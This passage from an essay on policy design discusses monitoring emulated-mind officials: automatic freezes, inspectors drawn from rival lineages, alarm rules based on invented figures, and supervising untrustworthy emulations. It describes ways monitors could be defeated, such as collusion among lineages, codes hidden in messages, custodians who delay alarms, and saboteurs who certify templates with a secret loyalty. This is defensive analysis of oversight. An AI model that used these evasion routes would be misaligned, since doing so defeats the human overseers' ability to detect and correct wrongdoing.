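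Writing the deadlines in subjective time wouldn't work for human recipients. Thirty subjective days would pass in 43 minutes and seven in 10 minutes, which is too little time for a committee to act. Emulated recipients could keep up, but they would need overseers of their own. Slowing the whole agency to human speed would restore the old deadlines but sacrifice most of the work it could do. It might also wrong the officials if they are entitled to a say in how fast they live, a question Gizmodo discusses under the name "time-rate rights".

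A narrower remedy is an automatic freeze. If an alarm met an agreed standard, the computers would preserve the relevant files and pause the disputed payments, and perhaps the officials who made them, until a human had reviewed the case. This would give an inspector general the power to halt activity, which the human office lacks. The inspector general would still not be running the programme, provided that the freeze ended soon and humans made the final decision.

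Speed can also help the overseer. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, points out that a four-year lead in a technological race would become four thousand years of working time at this speed. An emulated inspector general could likewise do 19 years of auditing in a week, if the agency gave it enough computing time and the officials under review weren't running even faster.

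### Inspectors from rival lineages

Shulman's proposal for monitoring emulations was meant for treaties. He imagines two countries that distrust each other, each with a government staffed by copies from its own lineage. They agree to restrict a dangerous technology and send teams with members from both lineages to check compliance.

The team of monitors would live inside an open-source program designed to prevent tampering. They would inspect incoming information jointly, but each would have an independent way to alert the outside world. Their messages would be public, and short so that codes would be harder to hide in them. The monitors would be reset regularly to saved states, so a country could admit them without fearing that they would use what they learned to attack it.

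An inspector general's office could copy most of this design. Suppose it uses three rival lineages, one chosen by the agency, one by a court and one by the opposition in the legislature. Suppose also that 5% of offices are guilty, and that each lineage independently reports 80% of the guilty offices and 4% of the innocent ones. The table uses these invented figures to compare rules for when the inspector general should raise an alarm.

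| Who must report | Share of wrongs reported | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| One lineage working alone | 80% | 51% |
| Any one of three | 99% | 31% |
| At least two of three | 90% | 91% |
| All three | 51% | Over 99% |

Shulman's separate alarms correspond to "any one of three". They miss almost nothing but are wrong more than two thirds of the time. A sensible compromise would let any member send an alarm to the overseer, which could respond with a quick check, but require two lineages to agree before the computers froze anything. That way, no lineage could silence the others or stop the agency's work by itself.

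### Help from untrustworthy emulations

All this assumes the office can find trustworthy inspectors. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, considers what might happen if the first useful emulations are unstable. They might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs that engineers have gradually altered to work better, rather than faithful copies of carefully chosen people. A company or country that waited for better ones could fall far behind its competitors.

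Shulman proposes using the untrustworthy emulations, under human supervision, to speed up the research needed to make trustworthy ones. The supervisors would have to prevent escape and sabotage, which would slow the work, but he argues that the gain in speed could still be large.

How much emulations speed up a project depends on how much of the work humans have to check. Suppose emulations work 100 times as fast as people. If 1% of the work must still happen at human speed, the project runs about 50 times as fast as a human one. If the share is 10%, it runs only about nine times as fast. Supervisors who don't understand the work will either check a great deal of it, which slows the project, or miss sabotage.

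Untrustworthy emulations would be most useful for tasks whose results are easier to check than to produce. An unstable auditor might search a million refunds and point to one with a forged address, and a clerk could confirm the forgery without trusting the auditor. They would be less useful for certifying that a new template is loyal, because a saboteur could approve one that shares its secret loyalty. Emulations from rival lineages could check one another's certificates, but humans would still need a way to test the final judgement.

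### Collusion, custody and slow recipients

Collusion would do more damage to a three-lineage office than ordinary mistakes would. If the lineages have a 10% chance of agreeing to hide a given wrong, the share of wrongs that at least one of them reports falls from 99% to about 89%. Adding two more lineages of the same quality would raise it only to 90%. The overseer would do better to make collusion harder through public messages and regular resets, which make it difficult for one monitor to repay another's favour.

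If three monitors agree to stay silent on Monday and are then reset to the same saved states, they may well make the same agreement on Tuesday, so the office could change the mix of saved states from week to week. Rival lineages may still share an interest in protecting their computing budget, so that budget should come from a source that doesn't depend on the agency's reputation.

Custody matters after a monitor has decided to speak. A separate alarm is useless if one operator can delay every message by a second. At 1,000 times human speed, that delay gives the operator's emulated allies nearly 17 minutes to find the sender and reset it. Each lineage would need its own connection to a different custodian, and each custodian would have to treat a missing routine signal as an alarm. Two dishonest custodians could still defeat the two-of-three rule for saved states.

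Problems with the recipients are harder to fix. If one office produced a single alarm every subjective month, its human overseer would receive about 33 a day, more than the Office of Special Counsel has recently referred to agency heads in a year. Emulated assistants could sort the alarms, but then the humans would be trusting another group of emulations to decide which warnings they saw. An overseer that wanted to read every alarm would have to slow the agency until its human staff could keep up, and would lose much of the extra work that emulated officials could do.
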